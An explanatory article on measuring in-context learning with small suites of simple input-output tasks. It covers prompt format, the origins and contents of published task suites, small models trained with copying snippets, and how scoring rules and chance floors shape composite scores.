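# Measuring in-context learning with small suites of simple input-output tasks

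## What is a function-style probe of in-context learning?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task better because of examples or other material in its prompt, with no change to the model. A function-style probe is a very short test of that ability. The tester picks a simple rule for turning an input into an output, such as "give the first word of the list" or "give the next day of the week", but never states it. The model receives a few worked pairs and then a new input, and the tester checks whether its output follows the rule. Sabry and Belz (2025) use the name in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* for nineteen existing tasks of this kind, which they ran on small models of their own.

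### Tokens, weights and attention heads

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token can be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, a punctuation mark or a line break. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a token was about 0.7 of a word on average (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). To write a longer text, the program picks a token, often the most probable one, appends it and repeats the process. When the right answer is one short word, generating a single token is often enough.

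The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with real text and slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens and then stop. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the weights as "frozen" from then on, and the model uses the same weights for every prompt. The prompt still strongly affects the probabilities, because the model uses each token in it to predict the next one.

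Attention heads carry information from one token to another. Most current language models are transformers, which have several attention heads in each of their layers. At every position in the text, a head computes how strongly to draw on each earlier position, then brings a mixture of information from those positions into the current one. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights that Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) studied in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, has 28 layers of 16 heads, or 448 heads in total. The model has to produce its answer to a probe at the last token of the prompt, and the earlier examples can affect the computation at that token only through attention heads.

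There are two ways to get a trained model to do a new task. One is fine-tuning, which trains the model further and changes its weights. According to Brown and colleagues, it typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The other is to put an instruction or a few examples in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged and has no effect once the prompt is gone. This is called few-shot prompting when there are several examples, one-shot when there is one, and zero-shot when there is only an instruction. For GPT-3, few-shot typically meant 10 to 100 examples, because that many fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in at once.

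Atkinson and Harsha (2024), in their course notes *In-context Learning*, define in-context learning as a fall in the model's loss as task examples are added to the prompt. (Loss is high when the model gives the correct text a low probability.) A score from prompts with ten examples therefore has to be compared with the score from fewer examples or none to show that the examples helped. In one task, GPT-3 had to recover a word with stray characters between its letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It succeeded on about 8% of the words with no example, 45% with one and 67% in the few-shot setting.

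### A specimen prompt

Here is a complete prompt for the task "give the first word", in the format that Todd and colleagues use by default.

```
Q: river, plum, chair
A: river

Q: lamp, tiger, cloud
A: lamp

Q: violin, bread, stone
A: violin

Q: garden, copper, mouse
A:
```

All of this text is the prompt. The markers "Q:" and "A:", the line breaks and the blank lines are the template, the fixed text around inputs and outputs. Each list with its answer is a demonstration. There are three demonstrations, so the shot count, k, is three and this is a 3-shot prompt. The last list, with nothing after its "A:", is the query, and the correct continuation is "garden".

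The demonstrations take the place of an instruction by narrowing down the possible rules. The first fits at least two rules, because "river" is both first in its list and last alphabetically. The second excludes the alphabetical rule, which would have given "tiger". The two rules also give different answers on the query, where the alphabetical rule gives "mouse".

In a real experiment, a program draws the demonstrations at random from a larger pool. The demonstration seed is the number that starts this draw, and the same seed always produces the same demonstrations in the same order. A pool of 1,000 lists allows 997,002,000 ordered draws of three, so any single prompt is a tiny sample of the possible prompts. A training seed, by contrast, determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data.

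Put formally, the rule is a function f that assigns one output f(x) to each input x. Leaving out the template, a prompt with k demonstrations and a query x′ is the sequence

p = (x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), x′)

and the model M answers correctly if M(p), its most probable continuation, equals f(x′). The tester does this for n queries and takes the share of correct answers:

score(f) = (number of queries for which M(p) = f(x′)) / n

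The function f appears in the prompt only through its values. A model that gets 140 of 200 queries right scores 70%.

Theorists describe in-context learning the same way. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) defines an in-context learning task as such a sequence, with real numbers for the inputs and outputs. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), models trained from scratch to learn linear functions from examples in the prompt predicted new values about as well as least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data. But those models were trained specifically to learn in context. A function-style probe usually tests a model trained on ordinary text, where lists followed by their first word appear rarely and by chance, if at all.

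### Why the tasks are so small

Testers also put examples in the prompt for other tests, such as MMLU, a well-known collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. But one solved question about contract law does little to help a model answer the next one, beyond showing that the answer is a single letter. If the model gets the next one wrong, it may have used the prompt poorly, or it may not know the law. *ICLEval* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to GLUE, an older set of language-understanding tests. One model could score lower than another because of weaker in-context learning or weaker language understanding. Some of the paper's own tasks replace names with random strings such as "521351caba13f591", which no model can complete from what it learned in training.

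With a rule like "first word", the tester knows exactly what the right answer is, and a program can check a model's answer against it by comparing two strings. Items are also easy to produce, and Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 for each of their word puzzles. Some small tasks have less clear-cut answers. The data Todd and colleagues used to build their antonym task listed both "difficult" and "complex" as opposites of "simple", so they had to choose one.

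Small tasks also suit small models, which is probably the most important practical reason to use them. Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights. The versions trained only on natural text scored 26.7%, 27.5% and 27.7% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Their mean scores over the nineteen probes were 5.3%, 9.6% and 20.0%. On MMLU alone, the largest model looks hardly better than the smallest. The probe scores are also low, but they rise clearly with model size.

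The same goes for models partway through training. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Chen and colleagues ran their copying and rule tasks on the checkpoints of Baichuan2-7B, a model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. Scores on these tasks climbed quickly and had nearly stopped rising by about 220 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the way through. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, kept rising. MMLU scores improved little before that point and a lot after it. In this model, at least, a knowledge test would not have shown when in-context learning developed.

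Finally, a tester can change one feature of a small task and keep everything else the same. For example, the list can have five words instead of three, or the answer can be the last word instead of the first. Chen and colleagues did this with a task where the model must find the entry for a given key in a dictionary of random strings. As they added more keys that resembled the right one, accuracy fell, more in some models than in others. Changing one feature of a question about contract law would probably turn it into a different question.

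These tasks still depend on abilities other than in-context learning. To name the next weekday, a model must already know the order of the weekdays. Spelling tasks require it to know which letters make up a word, though it receives text as tokens rather than letters. GPT-3 reversed the letters of a word correctly less than 1% of the time even with examples, and Brown and colleagues note that such tasks require the model to take tokens apart. A model could learn the rule "reverse the word" from the examples and still fail because it doesn't know the spelling. Tokenization can also affect copying. On the task of completing a random string that had appeared earlier in the text, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, scored 0.89, while the much larger LLaMA3-8B scored 0.57. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the models split text into tokens.

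GPT-2 had shown early signs of in-context learning, but few-shot prompting became prominent with GPT-3 in 2020. Most of the GPT-3 evaluation used established language tests. Brown and colleagues added ten arithmetic tasks and five word puzzles of their own to test patterns that were unlikely to appear in the model's training data. Larger suites of still simpler tasks followed from research into how a model internally represents the task that its prompt demonstrates. That research needed many distinct rules, each easy enough for the model to carry out, so Todd and colleagues assembled a suite of more than forty tasks. Sabry and Belz took their tasks from this suite.

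### Three routes to the same right answer

If a model completes the specimen prompt with "garden", it may have learned the rule from the demonstrations, with nothing in its weights favoring that mapping beforehand. Or it may have learned the rule in training and used the demonstrations only to identify which of many familiar rules to apply. The second explanation is the natural one for a weekday task, since "Tuesday" follows "Monday" in many documents. Brown and colleagues describe a spectrum between the two and leave open where GPT-3 falls on it, adding that its position may vary by task.

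A default habit can also produce "garden". In every demonstration the word after "A:" repeats the word after "Q:", so a model that tends to repeat the start of the latest line will always be right without using the pairs. The results of Sabry and Belz suggest that this happens in practice. Their 1-billion-weight model, trained on natural text, scored 69.4% at choosing the first of three words. When they shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that the pairs no longer followed the rule, it still scored 54.9%. At choosing the last of three words, with proper demonstrations, it scored 4.4%. Finding the last word may be somewhat harder than finding the first, but a model that had learned from the pairs which position to pick should not do so much worse. A tendency to copy the first word explains these scores better.

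A model can also copy from a demonstration instead of the query. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a test in which copying this way gives a different answer from applying the rule. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then demonstrates some combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model has to complete a new one, "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest demonstration gives "wug-or-um". The endings change with every prompt, so a model cannot have memorized the answer in training.

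Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities that 17 models gave to the two forms. Six put at least 70% of the combined probability on the copied form, eight put at most 30% on it, and three fell in between. Model size did not determine which form a model preferred. Pythia-12B preferred the copied form, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many weights, preferred the correct form.

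## Which tasks are used, and where do they come from?

Some tasks are easier than others for a model to get right by copying or out of habit. A model that always repeats the first word of the latest line gets full marks for "give the first word" and none for "name the capital of this country". Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing exactly what the task contains, but for several tasks in the suite that Todd and colleagues assembled, the published descriptions contradict each other.

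### Building a suite of more than forty tasks

Todd and colleagues built their suite to search for function vectors, internal patterns that make a model carry out a demonstrated task. Their summary lists 37 tasks, but most of the word-list tasks come in both a three-word and a five-word version, which brings the total to more than forty. They put the data and code online, so other researchers can run the same tasks on other models. *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings* (2025) uses 57 tasks from the suite.

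Some of the data comes from older datasets. For antonyms and synonyms, Todd and colleagues started from a research collection of adjective, noun and verb pairs. They removed duplicates and kept only pairs in which both words are single tokens, which left 2,398 antonym pairs and 2,881 synonym pairs. For translation, they took bilingual word lists and removed cognates, words that look alike in both languages and that a model could get right by copying. That left 4,705 English-French, 5,154 English-German and 5,200 English-Spanish pairs. When a word had several listed translations, such as "respuesta" and "contestar" for "answer" in Spanish, they had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, choose one after seeing ten examples, and they checked the choice by hand.

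For other tasks, the researchers asked ChatGPT to write the lists, such as words to capitalize, countries with their capitals and currencies, and verbs with their past tenses. This is quick but introduces errors. ChatGPT invented some national parks, so the researchers checked the park-country pairs by hand, and they also corrected the past tenses. The country-capital set has 197 pairs, far fewer than the translation sets, because there are not many countries.

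They call a task abstractive if the model has to produce something that is not in the prompt, and extractive if it only has to retrieve the answer from the prompt. Giving a country's capital is abstractive, and picking the last word of a list is extractive. By their count, 24 of the 37 listed tasks are abstractive. The line is a little blurry, since they count CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, as abstractive even though each question comes with five lettered options and the answer is one of those letters.

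Three of the extractive tasks use sentences from CoNLL-2003, a dataset in which annotators marked the names of people, places and organizations. In one task the model has to give the person named in the sentence, in another the place, and in the third the organization. The suite includes only sentences with exactly one name of the relevant kind, so that there is only one right answer.

### What each kind of task requires

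In the alphabetical tasks, the query is a list of three or five words, and the answer is the word that comes first (or last) in alphabetical order. For "river, plum, chair", the first word is "chair". The model has to know which letter each word begins with, compare the letters and copy out the right word. If two words begin with the same letter, it needs the second letter too. This is surprisingly hard for models that can do most of the suite. Neither GPT-J nor the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 did better than chance at picking the alphabetically first word. Todd and colleagues did not analyze such tasks further.

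Selection by position uses the same kind of list, but the answer is the first, middle or last word, regardless of spelling or meaning. The model has to work out from the examples which position to pick and then find the word there. The template helps with the first and last words, because the first directly follows the "Q:" marker and the last directly precedes a line break. Nothing marks the middle of a five-word list, so the model has to count or do something equivalent.

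Without examples in the prompt, language models are better at giving the first item in a list than the last. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested seven models on similar tasks with letters instead of words, such as "a,b,c → a". With no examples, the models scored between 30% and 96% at giving the first letter, and between 2% and 24% at giving the last. With examples, every model scored at least 92% on both tasks. A high score for "last" is therefore much better evidence that the examples had an effect.

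Selection by category depends on what the words mean. In the "fruit vs. animal" task, the query might be "horse, apple, tiger" and the answer "apple". Other versions contrast colors with animals, verbs with adjectives, and objects with concepts. Each list Todd and colleagues built has exactly one word from the right category, and all the other words come from one other category, so the right answer is always the odd one out. A model could therefore pick "apple" because it differs from the other words, without inferring from the examples that the category is fruit. A list with one fruit, one animal and one tool would prevent this shortcut.

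In two tasks, the model must give the next or the previous item in a series. The pairs mix weekdays, months, letters, and numbers written as digits or words. The model has to recognize which series the query belongs to, infer the direction from the examples, and know the series well enough to move one step along it. Some of the series wrap around, so the item after "December" is "January" and the letter before "a" is "z".

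Moving backward through the alphabet is harder than moving forward. Hendel and colleagues measured 86% accuracy for GPT-J on the next letter and 42% on the previous letter. LLaMA 30B, a model five times as large, scored 96% and 80%. The examples show the direction equally clearly in both tasks, so the difference probably comes from what the models learned in training, since very few texts list the alphabet backward.

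In the word-length task, the model must give the number of letters in a word, as in "discuss → 7". Common words have a narrow range of lengths, so a model that always gives the same plausible number will be right fairly often.

Most of the other abstractive tasks depend on knowledge, such as a word's translation, plural or past tense, the sport an athlete plays, or the company that makes a product. The examples can show that the answer should be a French word, but the model must already have learned the translation.

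### What the letter-case tasks contain

It is hard to establish what the suite's capital-letter tasks are. Todd and colleagues list "capitalize" and "capitalize first letter" as two tasks, but describe both as returning the input word with a capital first letter. Sabry and Belz describe "capitalize" as putting the whole word in capitals.

The example pairs in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings* largely settle the matter. Several of them have a single letter as the output. Matched to the task names in the most plausible way, they differ from the descriptions that Sabry and Belz give in every case:

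| Task | As described by Sabry and Belz | Probable content of the data |
|---|---|---|
| capitalize | hello → HELLO | without → Without |
| capitalize_first_letter | alpha → Alpha | deliver → D |
| capitalize_last_letter | gamma → gammA | clean → N |
| lowercase_last_letter | GammA → Gamma | PILLOW → w |
| next_capital_letter | A → B | microphone → N |

Other evidence also suggests that "capitalize first letter" means giving only the letter. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), which also uses tasks from the suite, calls "capitalize-first-letter" a many-to-one relation, meaning that many inputs share one output. That fits "deliver → D", because "dog" and "dinner" also give "D", but not "alpha → Alpha", where each word has its own answer. Todd and colleagues also report separate results for GPT-J on two harder versions, in which the model first has to find the last word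 of a list. With ten examples, it scored 91% at capitalizing that word and 75% on the "capitalize first letter" version, a gap that would be unlikely if the tasks were the same.

So "capitalize" matches Todd and colleagues' description, and "capitalize_first_letter" very likely matches neither published description. The remaining task in this group, "lowercase_first_letter", probably also outputs a single letter, by analogy with "PILLOW → w". If Sabry and Belz ran the published data unchanged, their scores are sound but are for somewhat different tasks from the ones they describe.

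The difference affects what a score means. To turn "without" into "Without", a model can rely on having seen both forms many times in training, but to answer "N" for "clean", it has to know how the word ends. The task "next_capital_letter" takes two steps, finding the first letter of "microphone" and then moving to the next letter of the alphabet. If the inputs were single letters, as the description "A → B" suggests, it would be a plain alphabet task with at most 26 different queries. Single-letter answers are also easier to guess, because a random capital letter is right about 4% of the time. Even so, Todd and colleagues found that Llama 2 with 13 billion weights did no better than chance at capitalizing the second letter of a word, a task that probably has pairs like "amazing → M".

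### Other suites

Hendel and colleagues published their suite online on the same day as Todd and colleagues, for a similar purpose. It has 18 tasks in four groups: letters and short lists of letters, translation, grammar, and facts such as a country's capital or a person's native language. They generated the letter tasks with a program. For translation, they took the most frequent words of a language and translated them with a software package. They allowed only single-token answers, which makes scoring simple but excludes many ordinary words and names.

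Letter tasks show the effect of examples very clearly. All seven models scored 100% at capitalizing a lowercase letter with examples, and close to zero without them. But there are only 26 letters to test. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) uses the same 18 kinds of task and sets aside part of each for development, which leaves 12 or 13 test queries for each letter task and up to 200 for each of the others. With 13 queries, one more correct answer raises the score by almost 8 percentage points. To limit this effect, the paper weights every query equally in its averages, rather than every task.

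Researchers have since extended this type of suite with more tasks or more phrasings of each task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) has 33 tasks in five categories. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) has only 12 tasks, with 60 to 95 pairs each, but it phrases every task in eight ways. For example, its phrasings for the past tense include "The past tense of X is" and "Yesterday I X, so I". Unlike the bare "Q:" and "A:" format, these phrasings contain verbal clues to the rule.

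| Suite | Tasks | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues | more than 40 | word lists, letter case, series, grammar, translation, facts, classification |
| Hendel and colleagues | 18 | letters, translation, grammar, facts; single-token answers |
| *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* | 33 | similar tasks in five categories |
| *Steerable but Not Decodable* | 12 | 60 to 95 pairs per task, each task in eight phrasings |
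| Sabry and Belz | 19 | word lists, letter case, series and word length, all from Todd and colleagues |

*Instruction Induction*, which Or Honovich and colleagues first published in 2022, is related to these suites but older. In its tasks, the model sees a few examples and has to describe the task in words, whereas a function-style probe only requires it to continue the pattern. Todd and colleagues reused one of its datasets, which contains 1,167 sentences from movie reviews, each at most ten words long, that the model has to label as positive or negative.

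### Small models trained for comparison

Researchers used most of these suites to study existing large models. Sabry and Belz trained their own models, so they knew what text each one was trained on and could change that text while keeping everything else the same. This makes their results unusually useful for judging the tasks.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Earlier research had linked these heads to in-context learning, so it might help to include some training text that exercises them directly. Sabry and Belz tested this by training models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights in four ways.

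The first group of models trained only on natural text from a large public collection called The Pile. The second group also trained on forward-copy snippets, each made of twenty random tokens, a space, and the same twenty tokens again. Shortened to five tokens, such a snippet looks like "A B C D E – A B C D E". Because the tokens are random, a model can't predict the first half at all, and it can predict the second half only by copying, which is what an induction head does. The third group trained on backward-copy snippets, in which the second half runs in reverse, as in "A B C D E – E D C B A". For the fourth group, each snippet was equally likely to run forward or backward.

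The snippets were most frequent at the start of training and gradually disappeared. Before each natural text, the training program inserted a snippet with probability

m(t) = 0.5 × (1 − t/T)

where t is the number of natural tokens so far and T is the planned total. The probability starts at 50%, is 25% halfway through, and reaches zero at the end. Sabry and Belz concentrated the snippets early to help trigger the formation of induction heads without disturbing the last stages of training.

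All models of the same size received the same amount of computation, with the same number of weight updates (about 40,000 for the smallest models) on 65,536 tokens each. This is a fair way to test whether snippets are worth the computation they use, but each snippet displaces some natural text. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that a model trained with snippets could therefore do worse partly because it had seen less natural text.

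The results also reflect a fairly heavy dose of snippets, and a lighter one might have done less harm. Sabry and Belz chose the dose in trials with the smallest model, using five standard benchmarks and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts new text (lower is better). They did not use the function-style probes to choose it. Perplexity was 21.8 with natural text alone, 23.9 with forward-copy snippets at a starting probability of 25%, and 26.0 at 50%. The average benchmark score was also about one point lower at 50% than at 25%, though that difference is within the noise. They still chose 50%, mainly because it produced stronger and more concentrated activity in the induction heads.

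Even the largest of these models was trained on very little text by current standards. Sabry and Belz followed a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per weight, which gives 2.6 billion tokens for the smallest model and roughly 20 billion for the largest. GPT-J, the smallest model that Todd and colleagues tested, had six billion weights and was trained on 402 billion tokens. The suite was made for models at least that large, so low scores from a model with a billion weights or fewer are to be expected.

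The choice of tasks only partly takes this into account. Ten of the nineteen use word lists, four of them alphabetical and six positional. Five are about letter case, and the rest are next item, previous item, next capital letter and word length. Sabry and Belz left out translation and factual tasks, which would mostly have shown how little knowledge such small models have, as well as selection by category. But they kept the alphabetical tasks, at which much larger models had done no better than chance. The selection is also narrow. Of the six tasks Todd and colleagues had picked to represent their suite, only "capitalize" is among the nineteen.

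Sabry and Belz tested all twelve combinations of three sizes and four kinds of training text on each of the nineteen tasks. They used ten demonstrations per prompt and averaged the results over three seeds, which gave 228 average scores. They then repeated the tests with one demonstration instead of ten, with the outputs shuffled among the demonstrations, with a more lenient scoring rule, and with some attention heads switched off. They published all the results task by task, so readers can check which tasks account for a change in the average.

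## How are answers scored, and what does the average over tasks hide?

Sabry and Belz average each model's results on the nineteen tasks into a composite score. Their 1-billion-weight model trained on natural text scored 20.0%. The three models of the same size that also trained on copying snippets scored 15.2% (forward), 14.7% (backward) and 14.9% (mixed). The natural-text model therefore looks clearly better at in-context learning, but the average hides that much of its lead comes from tasks where the answer repeats the beginning of the query.

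### From probabilities to a composite score

The tester scores an answer by checking whether the model's most probable next token is the right one. The specimen prompt, for example, ends with the list "garden, copper, mouse". If the model gives "garden" 41%, "copper" 22% and "mouse" 9%, and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens, the answer counts as correct because "garden" is both the most probable token and the right one.

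Sabry and Belz call this measure HITS@1, and Todd and colleagues call it top-1 accuracy. It records only whether the model gave the right answer the highest probability. A right answer ranked first gets the same score at 41% as at 99%, and one ranked a close second gets zero.

Averaging a task's accuracy over the three demonstration seeds gives one score per task. The composite is the unweighted mean of these scores, a₁ to a₁₉:

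composite = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₉) / 19

Every task counts equally, even if its answers are easy to guess or it closely resembles another task in the suite. A 19-point gain on one task raises the composite by one point, as much as a one-point gain on every task.

### Answers longer than one token

Comparing single tokens works well if every answer is one token long, as in the antonym and synonym data. Other tasks have longer answers, and for these Todd and colleagues check only the first token. A model asked for the capital of Costa Rica can then be marked correct for "San", even if it would have gone on to write "San Salvador". The same problem arises with Haiti, Mauritius and Papua New Guinea, whose capitals all begin with "Port".

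The problem is worse when the rule changes a late part of the answer. Sabry and Belz describe one of their tasks as turning "gamma" into "gammA". If a tokenizer splits "gammA" into "gam", "m" and "A", the comparison stops at "gam" and never reaches the capital letter. (The answers in the actual data are probably single letters, in which case the problem did not arise.)

First-token scoring can also be too strict. Most tokenizers have one token for "river" with a space before it and another for "river" without one. After "A:", a model will normally produce the token with the space, so scoring against the token without it will mark correct answers as wrong.

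The alternative is to let the model write out its whole answer and require an exact match. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to compare text models with models trained on DNA. Its tasks turn one string of eight binary symbols into another, for example by reversing it, and all eight symbols of the answer must be right. A random string is right 0.4% of the time (1 in 256). If only the first symbol were scored, random answers would be right half the time.

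Even exact-match scoring requires deciding which differences to ignore. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, scored three tasks by exact match but ignored case and punctuation. This is sensible for factual questions, but in the "capitalize" task it would give full marks to a model that copied the word unchanged. Todd and colleagues use a looser rule when they test a model in the middle of an ordinary sentence: the right word only has to appear within the next five tokens.

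A score also depends on which queries it includes. For many of their results on function vectors, Todd and colleagues kept only the queries that the model had already answered correctly with ten demonstrations. This suited their aim of measuring how much of an existing ability a vector could restore, but a score of 80% on such a subset means something different from 80% on all queries.

### Counting the top three tokens

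HITS@3 counts an answer as correct if the right token is among the model's three most probable. For the 1-billion-weight natural-text model, the composite rises from 20.0% under HITS@1 to 33.4% under HITS@3, so the right token came second or third for about 13% of queries, averaged over tasks. Sabry and Belz report that their four kinds of training text rank the same under both measures and that the gaps hardly change. They describe HITS@3 as the usual measure for this suite, although Todd and colleagues' main accuracy figures are top-1.

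HITS@3 is much easier than HITS@1 to satisfy without knowing the rule, so the extra 13 points don't necessarily reflect ability that HITS@1 was too strict to detect. If the query is a list of three words, a model that ranks those three words above all other tokens, in any order, is always right. With five words, a model that ranks them above all other tokens in random order is right 60% of the time.

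Ten of the nineteen tasks use such lists, five with three words and five with five. A model that knew only that the answer was somewhere in the list, and failed every other task, would have a HITS@3 composite of

(5 × 100 + 5 × 60) / 19 = 42.1%

which is well above 33.4%. (This figure is not from Sabry and Belz. It follows from the make-up of their suite.) Under HITS@1, the same model would score 33.3% on the short lists and 20% on the long ones, for a composite of 14.0%. HITS@3 is useful for checking whether a ranking of models depends on the scoring rule, but HITS@1 is the better measure of whether a model has found the rule.

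### What a score has to beat

A task's floor is the score a model could reach by a simple method that ignores the demonstrated rule. Floors differ between tasks, and the composite score does not adjust for them.

For tasks with few possible answers, the natural baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Todd and colleagues calculate it as the share of items with that answer, which is at least 50% in a task of labeling movie reviews as positive or negative. When they searched GPT-J for the attention heads that matter most, they used only the 18 tasks on which the model beat this baseline with ten demonstrations.

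For most tasks with word lists, Sabry and Belz set the chance level at one divided by the length of the list (33.3% for three words, 20% for five), which is what a model would score by picking a word from the list at random. GPT-J and Llama 2 failed to beat chance at finding the alphabetically first word, so Todd and colleagues set that task aside. Sabry and Belz kept four alphabetical tasks, which make up more than a fifth of their composite score.

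The majority answer is a slightly unfair standard, because a model has no access to answer frequencies across the whole dataset. Breslow and colleagues use a "mode baseline" that depends only on the prompt. It answers every query with the most common output among the demonstrations, breaking ties at random. If the demonstrated answers in a word-length task were 5, 7, 4, 7, 6, 7, 8, 5, 9 and 7, it would always answer 7. In a task like "first word", where the demonstrated answers are nearly all different, it would almost always be wrong.

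This floor was surprisingly hard to beat. With a single demonstration, the DNA models scored far below it. The largest, with 40 billion weights, was significantly above it from 16 demonstrations on, and the smallest, with 1 billion, only from 64. Most of the text models were consistently and significantly above it only at 128 demonstrations. The mode baseline did not improve with more demonstrations, so the models' gains must have come from using the query as well as the list of earlier outputs. A tester who checked only whether accuracy was above zero would have concluded much too early that the models had learned the rule.

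Another simple method is to copy the first item of the query. It gets full marks on "first of three" and "first of five", and a third or a fifth of the marks on the alphabetical tasks. Multiple-choice tests can have a similar floor. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) calculates the MMLU score of an untrained model that gives every token the same probability and has to choose among the option letters. All the options tie, and the standard scoring program resolves ties in favor of the first one, so the model scores 22.95%, the share of questions whose right answer is listed first.

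### Correcting for chance

Kapl and colleagues correct for floors with a formula. If a is the accuracy on a task and c is the accuracy expected by chance, the chance-centered accuracy is

(a − c) / (1 − c)

Chance-adjusted accuracy is zero for a model that guesses and one, or 100%, for a model that is always right. It was used to average five multiple-choice tests with different numbers of options. Chance is 50% on the test with two options and 20% on the one with five, so a raw average would mix scores with different baselines. The adjustment was not applied to tasks where the model writes its own answer, since these have no fixed set of options to guess from.

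The formula gives the natural-text model of Sabry and Belz negative scores on some tasks. Its 69.4% on "first of three" becomes 54%, but its 4.4% on "last of three" becomes −43% and its 19.7% on "alphabetically first of three" becomes −20%. Over all ten tasks with word lists, its mean chance-centered accuracy is −9%. Its mean raw accuracy on these tasks is 20.3%, while picking words from the lists at random would average 26.7%.

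A model can score below chance for two reasons. It may strongly prefer a wrong item. For example, a model that copies the first word of the list most of the time will rarely give the last. It may also answer with a word that isn't in the list, since it chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary. The chance rate of one over the list length applies only to a model that already limits its answers to the list.

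Schaeffer and Koyejo separate these two parts for multiple-choice questions. In terms of probabilities, their breakdown amounts to

P(right answer) = P(any of the options) × P(right option, given any option) × P(right wording, given the right option)

They measure each part in bits, with more bits for a lower probability, and call the three parts the format, decision and rendering terms. For an untrained model with a favorable tokenizer, the right answer to an MMLU question takes about 135 bits on average, of which 95.5 are for producing any of the options and 40.0 are for choosing the right one. If the tester compares only the listed options, accuracy depends only on the decision term.

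HITS@1 on a function-style probe compares the right answer with every other token. A model can fail "last of three" by giving the wrong word from the list, a line break or some unrelated word. The published scores do not separate these failures. A tester could easily separate them by also comparing the probabilities of the listed words alone, and correcting for chance would then make sense.

### The nineteen scores behind the average

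The table shows the ten-shot HITS@1 scores of two models with 1 billion weights, one trained on natural text alone and one also trained on forward-copy snippets. The last column shows the score of a rule that always gives the first item of a word list and fails every other task. The first two columns are from Sabry and Belz. The other two columns and the figures derived from the table below are new calculations, which assume that the words in each list are in random order.

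| Task | Natural text | Forward copy | Difference | Always first item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capitalize | 54.8 | 33.4 | +21.4 | 0 |
| first of three | 69.4 | 52.4 | +17.0 | 100 |
| capitalize first letter | 28.6 | 13.7 | +14.9 | 0 |
| first of five | 55.5 | 42.6 | +12.9 | 100 |
| lowercase first letter | 28.5 | 20.1 | +8.4 | 0 |
| alphabetically last of three | 20.8 | 15.8 | +5.0 | 33.3 |
| next item | 16.8 | 11.8 | +5.0 | 0 |
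| previous item | 15.1 | 10.3 | +4.8 | 0 |
| alphabetically first of three | 19.7 | 15.1 | +4.6 | 33.3 |
| alphabetically first of five | 12.4 | 10.9 | +1.5 | 20 |
| alphabetically last of five | 9.9 | 8.5 | +1.4 | 20 |
| lowercase last letter | 10.5 | 9.6 | +0.9 | 0 |
| capitalize last letter | 8.3 | 8.6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| middle of five | 2.7 | 3.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| word length | 12.8 | 13.3 | −0.5 | 0 |
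| last of five | 3.9 | 4.6 | −0.7 | 0 |
| last of three | 4.4 | 5.4 | −1.0 | 0 |
| next capital letter | 2.4 | 3.6 | −1.2 | 0 |
| middle of three | 4.2 | 6.0 | −1.8 | 0 |
| **Composite** | **20.0** | **15.2** | **+4.8** | **16.1** |

The natural-text model's scores range from 2.4% to 69.4%, and only a few are close to the mean of 20.0%. The model tends to copy the first word, which lowers its scores on the middle position (4.2% with three words) as much as on the last (4.4%).

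The alphabetical scores look more promising at first. The model finds the alphabetically first of three words 19.7% of the time and the alphabetically last 20.8% of the time, which is much better than its 4% on the middle and last positions. But copying the first item accounts for nearly all of this. On "first of three", the model gives the first word 69.4% of the time. Suppose it does the same on the alphabetical tasks and pays no attention to spelling. In a randomly ordered list, the first word is also the alphabetically first in one case out of three, and the alphabetically last in another one out of three. The expected score on both tasks is therefore

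69.4% / 3 = 23.1%

For lists of five words, the same calculation gives 55.5% / 5 = 11.1%, and the observed scores are 12.4% and 9.9%.

The prediction for three words is slightly too high, probably because the demonstrations in an alphabetical task do not consistently favor the first item. With shuffled answers, the model gave the first word 54.9% of the time, which would predict 18.3%. Both observed scores lie between 18.3% and 23.1%. The calculation also works reasonably well for the forward-copy model. For three words, it predicts 17.5%, and the scores were 15.1% and 15.8%. For five words, it predicts 8.5%, and the scores were 10.9% and 8.5%.

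This holds even if the model doesn't copy the first item. If it answers with a word from a three-word list 60% of the time, and its choice has nothing to do with the alphabet, it will score 20% on both tasks. It could improve from 20% to 33% just by answering with a listed word every time, without learning anything about alphabetical order. The scores can therefore be explained without any alphabetical ability, but they don't rule it out, because a model with some ability could get the same scores if it often answered with words outside the list. To distinguish these cases, a tester would have to record which word the model chose for each query.

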